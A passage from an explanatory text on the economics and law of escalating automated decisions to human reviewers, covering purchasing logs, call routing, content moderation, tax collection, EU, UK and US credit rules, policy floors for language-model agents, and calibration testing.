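A credit order requires one decision, but many business processes require several, and a human may have to step in more than once. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Biplab Pal and Santanu Bhattacharya measured the trade-off in the purchasing records of a multinational company. Each case in the records follows one purchased item through stages such as the order, the delivery and the invoice. The records cover 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events, or about six events per case.

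The gate described earlier escalates a step if any of the following is true:

- The historical records contain fewer than 50 examples of the current state.
- The entropy of the next step is above a chosen limit.
- A risk score between 0 and 1, based on the typical amount of money in that state, is above 0.6.

A limit of 2 bits allows as much uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely steps. Raising the limit lets the software act in less predictable situations.

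Pal and Bhattacharya built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the remaining 50,347. When the gate doesn't escalate, the agent takes the most common past step for that state. A case counts as safely completed if every step either went to a human or matched what happened next in the records.

| Entropy limit (bits) | Human touches per case | Automatic steps that matched the records | Cases safely completed | Cases safely completed without a human |
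|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 | 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 | 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Loosening the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saved 1.12 human touches per case but lowered safe completion by 10.4 percentage points. The company saved about 13 touches for each safe completion it lost between 1.5 and 2.0 bits, but only about eight between 2.0 and 2.25 bits. As on the supplier's curve, each review is worth more when there are fewer of them.

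Pal and Bhattacharya also give a formula for the cost of a case:

cost = (cost of an automatic step × number of steps) + (extra cost of a human step × human touches) + (cost of an error × wrong automatic steps).

Test cases averaged about 5.5 decisions each. Based on the table, wrong automatic steps therefore rose from about 0.8 per case under the strictest limit to about 1.4 under the loosest. The strictest limit is cheaper only if an error costs more than about 1.9 times the extra cost of a human step.

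This calculation favours human review too much because the test counts every escalated step as correct. If humans got 90% of their steps right and every case had the average number of touches, safe completion would be roughly 40% at the strictest limit and 37% at the loosest, so most of the difference between the two limits would disappear.

An automatic step counts as correct if it matches past practice, so repeating a clerk's old mistake counts as a success and taking a better step counts as an error. Some mismatches are probably harmless, since a purchasing process often allows several next steps. The test also doesn't measure how well a belief would guide escalation, because the gate's states contain only recorded facts.

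The records are more reliable as evidence of how the escalation rate depends on whether steps or cases are counted. On the full set of records, with a limit of 2.0 bits, 72.2% of steps passed the gate, but only 49.6% of cases finished without an escalation. (The safe completion figure in the table is also 49.6%, but this is a coincidence.) The company could therefore report an escalation rate of 27.8% per step or 50.4% per case for the same gate.

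A case avoids escalation only if all its steps pass. If steps passed independently, a typical case with four decisions would have a 0.722⁴, or 27%, chance of avoiding escalation. The actual share is higher because escalations cluster in some cases, leaving others with none. With a limit of 1.5 bits, 53.3% of steps passed, but only 7.1% of cases avoided escalation.

This large difference between the two limits comes from a few busy points in the process. In the test data, 33 states had an entropy between 1.5 and 2.0 bits, most of them at common events such as creating an order or recording a delivery. These states accounted for only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one. A company that wants fewer interrupted cases should look first at the states that most cases pass through.

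The supplier can measure its escalation rate by order or by customer. In the invented batch, the best rate is 17% per order. If every order had an independent 17% chance of escalation, about 89% of customers who order monthly would be reviewed at least once a year. The true share would be lower, because the belief about a customer's risk tends to stay high or low for several months. When a lender or insurer publishes an automation rate, readers need to know whether it counts individual checks, whole applications or customers, and whether it includes automatic refusals.

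A company can estimate part of this trade-off before it automates anything. Pal and Bhattacharya used the historical records to predict how often automatic steps would match at each entropy limit, and the predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average. At 2.0 bits, they predicted 67.5% and observed 63.7%. The predictions are accurate enough for a rough staffing plan, but they don't measure how good the reviewers are.

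### How queues raise the cost of a review

Orders arrive unevenly and wait in a queue, so each escalation delays the orders behind it. The fixed number of reviews assumed so far leaves out this delay. Suppose the supplier's reviewers can handle ten orders an hour, and an hour's delay costs an average of 20 per order because some customers cancel (both figures are invented). The simplest model of a queue, in which arrivals and review times vary at random, gives the following results.

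| Orders escalated per hour | Average time until a decision | Total delay caused by one more order | Cost of that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 50 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 200 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 40 hours | 800 |

At 9.5 orders an hour, one more order waits two hours and adds a total of 38 hours to the waiting times of others. This delay adds 800 to the cost of its review, on top of the fee. The supplier should still escalate an order at 15%, because review gains 840, but it should approve one at 5%, because review would gain only 380. The cost of delay works like a shadow price that changes from hour to hour, so the supplier can escalate both again when the queue shortens.

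In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) studied when a telephone system should transfer a caller to a receptionist. Microsoft's system used speech recognition to find the right person among more than 20,000 names. In about 60,000 recorded calls, it connected 45% of callers to the person they wanted, while 25% asked for a receptionist and 13% hung up. Horvitz and Paek trained models to predict, at each step of a call, how the call would end and how long that would take.

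Their rule compares two expected times. A transfer takes w, the current wait for a receptionist. Continuing takes t, the expected remaining time with the machine, plus w again if the call ends with a receptionist anyway. If the probability of that is p, the system should transfer the caller when

w < t + p × w, or w < t ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose a caller would spend another 30 seconds with the automated system. If there is a 50% chance that a receptionist will still have to take the call, the system should transfer it now whenever the wait for a receptionist is under a minute. If the chance is 80%, the limit rises to two and a half minutes. The decision therefore depends on the wait as well as the chance that a receptionist will be needed, so the system should transfer some calls on a quiet morning that it should keep on a busy one.

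In simulations on recorded calls that had ended with a request for a receptionist, the rule transferred every caller before that request when there was no wait. As the assumed wait grew to two minutes, it transferred fewer callers early. These results assume that the receptionist always solves the problem and that one more transfer doesn't noticeably lengthen the queue. The second assumption is reasonable for one call in a large call centre, but a rule applied to every call can lengthen the queue considerably.

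For this reason, *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) combined predictions of failed calls with a model of call volume and service time. Horvitz and Paek suggest also using such simulations to choose the number of staff. They describe a fuller version of the rule that puts a price on callers' waiting time, receptionists' work and customers who hang up.

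The supplier can use the shadow price to decide how many reviewers to hire. Suppose it receives the invented batch every week, can already review 50 orders, and can hire reviewers who each handle 60 orders for 9,000 a week, which is again 150 per review. The first two hires would each add 22,800 a week after their pay. A third would have no orders left worth reviewing, but could still be worth hiring if orders arrive in bursts, since spare capacity keeps the queue short.

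### Cut-offs that follow the queue

Fixed cut-offs work badly when the workload varies. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study this problem in the moderation of harmful posts on social networks. In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms typically remove posts above one cut-off, keep posts below another, and send those in between to reviewers. Fixed cut-offs therefore overload reviewers in busy hours and leave them idle in quiet ones, even though posts just outside the review range go unchecked.

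Lykouris and Weng propose a rule whose cut-offs for escalation change with the length of the queue. For each type of post, it calculates the expected harm of a wrong automatic decision over the time that people will see the post. It sends the post to a reviewer only if this harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, is greater than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The rule uses the length of the queue to account for the harm from delay, so the platform doesn't need to forecast the workload. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how long that type takes to review.

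They measure each rule's loss against an ideal rule with the same review capacity. They prove that when posts stay visible for up to ℓ periods, the loss from using only AI or only humans can grow in proportion to ℓ, while the loss under their rule grows at most in proportion to the square root of ℓ. Making posts last four times as long therefore only doubles the limit on their rule's loss. In their simulations, the rule also performs much better than rules that ignore the queue.

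Lykouris and Weng also warn against concentrating on borderline cases. Two types of post can have the same average harm even if the harm varies much more from post to post in one of them, and a review reveals more about the variable type. This is another reason for the supplier to give new customers their own review band.

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always find the truth, but the supplier's reviewer does not. The supplier should therefore replace the expected harm in this rule with the gain from a review by its own staff. A perfect reviewer would gain 850 on an order at 50% and 750 on one at 5%, so the order at 50% would come first. With the supplier's actual reviewer, the order at 50% should not go to review.

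Reviews also provide data for future decisions, a benefit that is missed when a rule considers only the current case. When Lykouris and Weng's system is too unsure whether a type of post is usually harmful, it sends one post of that type to the front of the queue, even if the review isn't worthwhile for that post alone. It allows only one of these posts in the queue at a time, so that they can't take up all the reviewers' time. Similarly, a supplier could reserve a few reviews a week for kinds of customers it knows little about.

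### Rationing staff in tax collection

*Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes a model that New York State's tax department has used in its daily work. The model takes staff limits into account and recommends what to do about each taxpayer with an unpaid debt: a letter, a phone call, a legal warrant, a seizure of money, a move to a specialised team, or no action.

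Each action takes staff time, and each team has a limited number of hours a day. A letter takes 0.01 hours, a phone call 0.14 and a field visit 0.625. The call centre has 225 hours a day, enough for about 1,600 phone calls if its staff do nothing else. Case transfers are also capped, for example at 330 a day to the team for high-value debts. About 300 legal and business rules determine which actions are allowed for each taxpayer.

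The model is a constrained Markov decision process. It estimates the long-term value of each action from past cases, and in each round of learning it solves a linear program that assigns actions within the staff limits. The value of an action therefore takes into account the staff time that later actions will need. For example, the department can't seize money without a warrant, so a warrant is worth less if nobody will have time for the seizure. Similarly, at b = 22.6%, buying the supplier's bank report first is worth 876 if a reviewer is available afterwards, but only 462 if the supplier has to decide alone.

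To test whether this foresight matters, Abe and colleagues added staff limits to records of charity mailings and a department store's marketing. On both sets of records, their method did better than one that ignores the limits while learning and applies them only when assigning actions. For the charity mailings, the difference was about 4% of what the original mailing policy had earned. This suggests that a company can get most of the benefit of rationing from a simple ranking at the end, as in the supplier's batch, and somewhat more by planning for scarcity from the start.

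The system also treats some similar taxpayers differently. In one group of 1,625, it recommended moving 201 to a district office and taking no action on the other 1,424, probably because the offices had no room for more. With capacity for 100 reviews, the supplier would also have to treat similar orders differently, since it could review only 50 of the 120 orders at 5%. Choosing these 50 at random would be fair to customers and would let the supplier check whether a review gains 380, by comparing the results with those of the 70 orders it approved automatically.

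The New York system began operating in December 2009, and the state expected it to save about 100 million dollars over three years. Best Practice AI's *New York State increased its collections from delinquent revenue by 8%* reports that collections rose by 83 million dollars from 2009 to 2010. This comparison has no control group, and the American economy was recovering from a recession, so the figures don't show how much of the increase the system caused. The model also uses only recorded facts about each taxpayer. A supplier that wanted to use it for hidden distress would have to add b to those facts.

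## Decisions that law or company policy sends to a human regardless of belief

New York's tax model chooses only among the actions that legal and business rules allow for each taxpayer. A supplier can handle a mandatory review the same way, by removing forbidden actions before the system compares the values of the rest. For example, if the law forbids automatic refusal, the system can only approve or escalate. The formula for planning ahead stays the same, except that "max over a" covers only the permitted actions.

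When a customer has paid late twice in a row, b is 62.7%, and the supplier would normally decline the order and earn 0. If it can't decline automatically, it escalates, because escalating loses 1,736 on average and approving loses 10,540. The 1,736 is the 150 fee plus an average of 2,257 lost when the reviewer wrongly approves distressed customers, minus an average of 671 earned on the sound orders the reviewer approves.

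Other rules forbid other actions, so their cost falls on different customers. The table shows the best action still allowed and its value with the same reviewer.

| Rule | b = 1% | b = 22.6% | b = 62.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approve: 1,800 | Escalate: 430 | Decline: 0 |
| No automatic refusal | Approve: 1,800 | Escalate: 430 | Escalate: −1,736 |
| No automatic approval | Escalate: 1,596 | Escalate: 430 | Decline: 0 |
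| A human decides every order | Escalate: 1,596 | Escalate: 430 | Escalate: −1,736 |

The table leaves out the bank report, so it shows no cost for the rules at 22.6%, where the supplier would escalate anyway. Buying the report first is worth 876 at this belief, because the supplier can refuse automatically after an adverse result. If every possible refusal must go to a reviewer, the report no longer changes the action, and the best plan is to escalate at once, which is worth 430. The rule then costs the supplier 446, unless the report also makes the reviewer more accurate.

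Mandatory reviews also use up reviewers' time. In the batch of 1,000 orders, a ban on automatic refusal sends reviewers the 30 orders at 50% as well as the 170 worth reviewing, which lowers the value of the batch by 31,500. If the reviewers can handle only 170 orders, they must also skip 30 of the orders at 5%, which lowers the value by another 11,400.

Removing illegal refusal from the system's options prevents the system from choosing it, whatever its belief about the risk. If a programmer entered the law as a cost instead, the system could still break it. If the fine is 50,000 and the chance of detection is 1%, the expected fine is 500. That is less than 1,736, so the system would refuse the customer illegally.

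### What the payoffs leave out

The payoffs in the example include only the supplier's money, not the harm to customers. Of the customers at 62.7%, 37.3% are sound, and an automatic refusal harms them. A small business may lose its stock for the season, and a consumer may lose a home loan.

A review prevents the wrongful refusal of 90% of these sound customers, or about 34 in every 100 orders. Dividing 1,736 by this share gives about 5,200. Judged by its results alone, the rule is therefore worthwhile if preventing one wrongful refusal is worth at least that much, on top of the supplier's own profit. Many people would also say that a customer should be able to correct a false record or explain a late payment, whatever the average result.

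The rule also partly protects against a wrong model. If the true share of distressed customers in this group is 20% instead of 62.7%, each review earns 570. The orders the reviewer approves can also reveal the error.

The cheapest way to comply is to have a reviewer confirm every refusal without reading the file, which defeats the purpose of the review. This costs the supplier only the fee of 150, while a reviewer who makes an independent judgement costs 1,736. The law therefore has to regulate the quality of the review as well as require one.

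### Refusing credit to people in the European Union

The main European rule is *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

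A company may decide automatically under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender relying on either can therefore refuse a loan automatically and have a person review the case on request.

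In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, which would not tell her how it weighted the factors in her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumers with low scores almost every time.

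The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so a lender can't wait for a complaint before checking whether it qualifies for an exception. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, but a lender that calculates b itself may not avoid the prohibition by adding a clerk who refuses almost everyone with a high b.

A second case concerned what the company must explain. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company has to explain which personal data it used and how, clearly enough for the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough and, according to the full judgment on BAILII, a legal database, neither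 is a detailed description of every step. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The court suggested telling customers how different data would have changed the result. The supplier can do this easily with its filter. For example, if the customer whose b was 62.7% had made the second payment on time, b would have been 11.1% and the order would have gone to a reviewer. A language model that judges the whole file in one step can also produce such an explanation, but the company would have to check that the explanation describes how the model actually decided.

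The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and adds separate duties for them. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but it does not require a person to decide every case. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that companies using such systems must also ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

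An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already in use on the new date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR applies despite the delay.

### Review on request in Britain, reasons in America

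The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the country's version of Article 22 with more permissive rules, which appear as Articles 22A to 22D in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The general prohibition remains only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, and for those that rely on one particular legal basis for processing data. Otherwise, a company may make significant decisions automatically if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. On 28 January 2026, the official text still marked most of this change as not yet in force, so a lender should confirm the start date before relying on it.

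Review on request is much cheaper for the lender than automatic escalation. Suppose that 20% of sound customers and 10% of distressed ones ask for a review after a refusal (invented figures). A request is then a favourable signal, which lowers b from 62.7% to 45.7%. The lender loses an average of 816 on each review, but only 13.7% of refused customers ask for one, so the average cost per refusal is 112, compared with 1,736 under automatic escalation. But the 80% of sound customers who never ask remain refused.

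American law focuses on explaining refusals and does not generally require a human to make or review them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify a consumer of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This "adverse-action notice" must give the specific main reasons or tell the consumer how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau that supplied it.

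For the supplier, these reasons could come from the log-odds calculation, which shows how much each signal raised b. The explanation should describe the signals in ordinary language, such as "two late payments in the past two months", because b alone does not explain the decision.

### Credit to companies

The GDPR and the AI Act's duties for credit scoring protect natural persons, not companies. Sole traders count as natural persons, even when buying stock for a business. American rules on adverse-action notices cover business credit too, but they are lighter for trade credit. A supplier must give written reasons for a refusal only if the customer asks in writing within 60 days of learning of it.

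The table summarises what a supplier can do at 62.7%, assuming it uses no sensitive data and the new British rules are in force.

| Customer | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Refuse automatically only under an exception | Refuse automatically, with review on request | Refuse automatically, with a notice of reasons |
| Sole trader buying on trade credit | Same as for a consumer | Same as for a consumer | Refuse automatically, with written reasons on request |
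| Limited company | Refuse automatically | Refuse automatically | Refuse automatically, with written reasons on request |

If the invented supplier sells only to limited companies, none of these laws requires it to lose 1,736. If it also sells to sole traders, it should record each customer's legal form and use that to decide which actions are permitted. A small company whose credit depends on its director's personal record is a harder case, because that record is personal data. The supplier should get legal advice before automatically refusing such customers.

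### When a human is meaningfully involved

Under the new British rules, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if no human was meaningfully involved, so a person's signature alone doesn't make it a human decision. The rules don't define meaningful involvement further, but anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The government can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

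European data protection authorities described human involvement more practically in guidelines they revised in 2018. It must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

A reviewer can meet this standard and still give b its full weight. At 62.7%, approving is profitable only if the reviewer finds evidence that is at least 15 times as common among sound customers as among distressed ones. A reassuring phone call would rarely be enough, but a bank guarantee might be. A reviewer who looks for such evidence, and is free to approve the order after finding it, is meaningfully involved even if most customers are still refused credit. A clerk who has 30 seconds per file, or who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the system, probably is not. Whether reviewers actually correct errors is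 a separate question that depends on what information they have that the system lacks.

### Approval limits, separate duties and irreversible actions

Companies also impose mandatory reviews on themselves, most commonly through an approval limit, which removes automatic approval for orders above a set amount. If an order is ten times the usual size and b is 1%, approving is worth 18,000 and escalating is worth 17,310, so the limit costs the company 690 on each such order.

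Separation of duties restricts who may decide. For example, an employee who changes a customer's credit limit is not allowed to approve that customer's next order, which makes fraud harder because it would take two people. In the model, "escalate" is still available, but the order can't go to that employee. The permitted actions therefore depend on earlier steps as well as the current order, so the system has to record who did what.

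This matters more when software agents carry out several steps in a row. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) notes that most authorisation systems check each request alone and return only "allow" or "deny". Tallam's design also considers what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that has read confidential data may lose permission to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. The possible responses include pausing, reducing the agent's permissions and escalating to a human. Tallam has tested the core software but not the full system with a live agent.

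Payments need stricter rules than most actions because a company often can't get the money back. A supplier can stop a shipment an hour after approving it by mistake, but it usually can't recall an instant bank transfer. If a company can prepare a payment without releasing it, it can automate the preparation and require human approval only for the release.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a points system for such rules in software that manages work orders for chains of stores. Each of the AI agent's 85 tools has a base risk level of low, medium, high or critical. The level rises by one if the action is irreversible, affects more than ten records or meets certain other conditions. It falls by one if the action affects a single record, and by another if it stays within the user's own store. Actions that end up at high or critical need human approval. The system saves the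 exact details of an action awaiting approval, so the agent can't change them after a person approves it.

Over four weeks, the agents made 1,247 calls that changed data, and Pan and Hou counted 23 needless escalations, or 1.8% of those calls. This percentage may make the rules look more precise than they are, because most such calls were never escalated. The average escalation rate for these calls was 18.3%, and if that rate held during the four weeks, about one escalation in ten was needless. Pan and Hou don't report how many risky actions went through without approval.

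The points can also cancel each other out. By the formula alone, a high-risk, irreversible action on one record in the user's own store gains one level and loses two, so it ends at medium and runs without approval. A company that wants a person to approve every irreversible payment should therefore make approval a fixed requirement instead of counting irreversibility as one factor in a score.

### A minimum that a language model cannot undercut

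A fixed requirement is especially useful if a language model chooses the action, because the model may identify a risk and still not escalate. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tests a design that addresses this problem, Governed APA. Agentic process automation (APA) means letting language models choose steps in a business process. The paper's example is registering new employees at a call-centre company, where each one needs one of three levels of checking: standard, enhanced or human approval.

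The system reaches a decision in four steps:

1. It checks that the employee's record is complete and valid.
2. The language model chooses one of the three levels and gives a reason and a confidence score.
3. A program calculates the minimum level from the company's policy. If the model's choice is lower, the program raises it to the minimum.
4. If the model's answer is unusable, the program applies the policy's own rule.

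The policy requires human approval for anyone with high-level data access who is also a manager, an executive or a contractor. High-level access alone, or contractor status alone, requires enhanced checks. The program reads these facts from the record rather than from the language model, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't lower the minimum level of review. If several rules apply, the strictest one sets that minimum.

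Pacella and colleagues tested the design on 166 synthetic employee profiles, 43 of which required human approval. They used two small, older language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters.

| Language model | Required approvals requested | Unnecessary approvals requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 of 43 | 10 |
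| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 of 43 | 8 |

Without the minimum, Qwen2.5 chose enhanced checks for all 43 sensitive profiles, which was one level too low. It was still right about whether human approval was needed in 74.1% of all cases, because most profiles didn't need it. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden the errors on the sensitive profiles.

The results with the minimum were bound to be perfect. The same policy determined both the minimum and the correct answers, so the system could not miss a required approval, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. The failure of Qwen2.5 alone is also less surprising because the prompt did not contain the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how often a current language model would break a rule it had been given. It does show that a company can guarantee compliance without knowing the answer, provided the records and the policy are correct.

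The test also suggests that this decision may not have needed a language model. In one run with Qwen2.5, the program raised the model's choice in 143 of 166 cases. A simple rule would have decided every case correctly. The design makes more sense when policy settles only some cases and the model can usefully decide the rest.

Setting a minimum level of caution doesn't prevent excessive caution, which is why Llama 3.1 continued to request unnecessary approvals. If the actions run from least to most cautious as approve, escalate and decline, a minimum of "escalate" still lets the system decline, which could break the law in the supplier's case. Where automatic refusal is illegal, the supplier needs a list of permitted actions instead. If several rules apply, the system may take only the actions that all of them permit.

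### When a fixed rule is worth its cost

Fixed rules are easier to audit than a review band. An auditor can check a ban on automatic refusals by searching for refused orders without a named reviewer. With a band, the auditor has to recalculate b from the customer's signals and know which costs and error rates applied that day to check whether the system escalated correctly.

They also continue to work when the model is wrong. The approval limit above costs 690 for each large order at b = 1%, but would gain 5,150 if the true risk were 5%. It is therefore worth having if the chance that the true risk is that high exceeds about 12%. It is reasonable to suspect such an error for unusually large orders, because the company has few past examples, but much less so for routine orders, for which it can compare b with thousands of outcomes.

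This protection fails if the information the rule relies on is wrong or easy to manipulate. A salesperson can split an order in two to keep each part below the limit, so the limit should apply to a customer's total orders over a week or month. A sole trader recorded as a company would lose the protection against automatic refusal.

The company can't drop a legal requirement just because it is expensive, but it can reconsider its own rules. For each mandatory review, it can record what the system would have done without the review and the expected cost of the difference. If an approval limit turns out to be too expensive, reviewing a random tenth of the large orders would reduce its average cost from 690 to 69 per order. The company would still learn whether the model underestimates the risk of large orders, but more slowly, and the reviews would no longer prevent losses on the other nine-tenths.

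## Testing whether the system escalates when it should

The review band protects the supplier only if b is roughly right. Suppose a customer's true probability of distress is 4%, but the system reports 2%. That is below the lower cut-off of 2.4%, so the system approves the order and the supplier earns 1,200 on average. With a review, the supplier would have earned 1,434, so the error costs about 234 per order. The error is also hard to notice, because 96 out of 100 such customers are sound.

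To look for errors like this before the system goes live, the supplier can check the system's beliefs against known outcomes, replay past orders through it, and run it beside the existing process without letting it act. Once the system is live, the supplier can audit a random sample of approvals and set alarms for changes in the data.

### Calibration near the cut-offs

A system is well calibrated if about 2% of the customers it rates at 2% turn out to be distressed, and the same holds for every other value of b. To test this, the supplier groups past orders by b and compares each group's average b with the share of distressed customers. The groups near 2.4% and 30.6% matter most, because an error costs money only if it moves b across a cut-off.

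| True b | Reported b | System's action | Best action | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | Approve | Escalate | 234 |
| 2% | 4% | Escalate | Approve | 58 |
| 28% | 35% | Decline | Escalate | 138 |
| 35% | 28% | Escalate | Decline | 240 |
| 50% | 70% | Decline | Decline | 0 |

The supplier needs several hundred orders to tell a 2% rate of distress from a 4% rate. Among 500 orders rated at 2%, it should expect 10 distressed customers if the rating is right and 20 if the true rate is 4%. If it treats 16 or more as a failed test, it will fail a correct rating slightly less than 5% of the time and detect a true rate of 4% about 85% of the time. A test with only 100 orders would have too few cases to be useful, because the supplier would expect two at the 2% rate and four at the 4% rate.

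The system approves orders below the lower cut-off, so their outcomes are on record. Near the upper cut-off, the supplier needs to approve a random sample of orders, because refused orders have no outcome to record.

If the test fails, it is better for the supplier to correct the transition and observation probabilities that caused the error than to adjust each reported b, such as by changing 2% to 4%. The filter starts each month from the previous month's belief, so adjusting only the reported values would leave the error in later months' calculations.

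### How much a wrong belief can cost

Shaikh proves a limit on the cost of wrong beliefs for a small language model that can hand tasks to a larger one. If the cut-off is at the break-even point, where both actions are equally good, the excess cost is at most L times the average error in the belief, where L is the cost of a wrong answer. The proof has three steps:

1. A wrong belief changes the action only if the true and reported beliefs are on opposite sides of the cut-off.
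2. The true belief is then at least as close to the cut-off as it is to the reported belief.
3. The difference in cost between the two actions is zero at the cut-off and grows in proportion to the distance from it, at a rate of L.

The supplier's reviewer also makes mistakes, so the rate at the lower cut-off is 14,600 instead of the full loss of 18,000. An error of two percentage points can therefore cost at most 292 per order, and in the example it costs 234.

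The limit doesn't hold at other cut-offs. Shaikh acknowledged this when withdrawing a broader claim from an earlier draft. Suppose a manager sets the lower cut-off at 5% even though the reviewers have spare time. A customer whose true b is 5.1% but whose reported b is 4.9% then gets an automatic approval, which costs 395 more than a review, whereas the limit would have been 29. Shaikh's full formula adds a term for the gap between the two actions at the chosen cut-off.

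The limit doesn't establish Shaikh's conclusion that improving calibration matters more than improving the decision rule, because it doesn't measure how much a bad rule worsens results. In Shaikh's simulation, the one-step rule did clearly worse than the optimal policy, although both used the same correct beliefs.

A system can also be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. In the invented batch of 1,000 orders, 3.65% of customers are distressed on average. A system that gave every customer a b of 3.65% would pass a calibration test, but it would escalate all 1,000 orders and reduce the value of the batch from 1,647,600 to 1,452,900. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for distressed and 0 for sound. Lower scores are better. The uniform 3.65% beliefs score 0.0352, while the original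 beliefs score 0.0275.

However, the Brier score barely changes with small errors at low probabilities, even when they are expensive. Reporting 2% for customers whose true probability is 4% costs 234 per order but raises their score only from 0.0384 to 0.0388. The supplier should use the Brier score to compare versions of the whole system, and count outcomes near the cut-offs to find the expensive errors.

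More data reduces the error in the beliefs, but slowly. Shaikh's theory predicts that halving the error takes about four times as many labelled cases, and simulation results matched this prediction. Even 25 labelled tasks brought the total cost within about 1% of the lowest possible, but each task supplied 40 clear signals. A supplier with a few failures a year and one payment a month per customer will need far more cases.

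### Why a low escalation rate is no evidence of safety

Shaikh also simulated a model that is confidently wrong. The small model failed about 40% of its tasks, and Shaikh gave some of these failures the same signals as successes. When 30% of the failures were disguised this way, the share of correct final answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed to the larger model fell from 47% to 37%. The disguised failures made up about 12% of all tasks, enough to explain both changes.

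The same thing could happen to the supplier. If customers rated at 5% learned to hide their late payments and the system rated them at 2%, the escalation rate would fall from 17% to 5%. The credit department would report less work and faster decisions, but the batch would be worth 45,600 less. A low escalation rate is therefore no evidence that the system is safe, because it could mean either that most customers are sound or that the system can't recognise the ones who aren't.

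Moving the cut-offs doesn't solve this problem, because any cut-off treats customers with the same b alike. The supplier needs signals that are harder to fake.

### Testing beliefs, forecasts and decisions separately

Suppose that orders approved at b = 2% earn an average of 1,200 instead of the expected 1,600. Perhaps 4% of these customers are distressed, so the belief is wrong. But the result would be the same if 2% were distressed, as reported, and each one cost the supplier 38,000 instead of 18,000. The first error requires better signal or transition probabilities, while the second requires a lower cut-off. The supplier can't tell from the profit alone which correction it needs.

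*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes testing each part of a POMDP separately. The table applies this framework to the supplier.

| Part | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Are 2% of the customers rated at 2% distressed? | Brier score and counts of outcomes |
| Forecast | Do approvals and reviews earn what the formulas predict? | Compare predicted and actual payoffs |
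| Policy | Do the chosen actions earn more than a simpler rule? | Compare the system with an amount limit, for example |
| Objective | Do the payoffs include everything the supplier cares about? | Managers' judgement |

A wrong list of hidden states affects all of these parts. Dixon gives the example of a single "inflation shock" state that covers both a growing economy and a shrinking one. Beliefs about the states on such a list can be consistent with each other and still be a poor basis for decisions, and better calibration won't fix this.

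Dixon tried the framework on an investment system with five hidden states, from "AI boom" to "crisis". Each month, a language model estimated the probability of each state, and the system used these estimates to invest in seven American companies, gold and government bonds. The system had the best return for its risk of six strategies, but dividing the money equally earned more in total.

The results of the belief tests looked much worse, and they showed errors that a test of final results alone would have missed. The language model gave "crisis" an average probability of 55.0%, but only 33.3% of months received that label. It gave "AI boom" an average probability of 7.4%, though 27.8% of months were labeled that way.

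A model's average probability for a state can match how often the state occurs, even if the probability wasn't high in the right months. Dixon considers the "inflation shock" state almost perfectly calibrated because the model gave it an average probability of 16.5% and it occurred in 16.7% of months. But the model's Brier score for this state was 0.142, slightly worse than the 0.139 it would have scored by giving the state a 16.7% probability every month.

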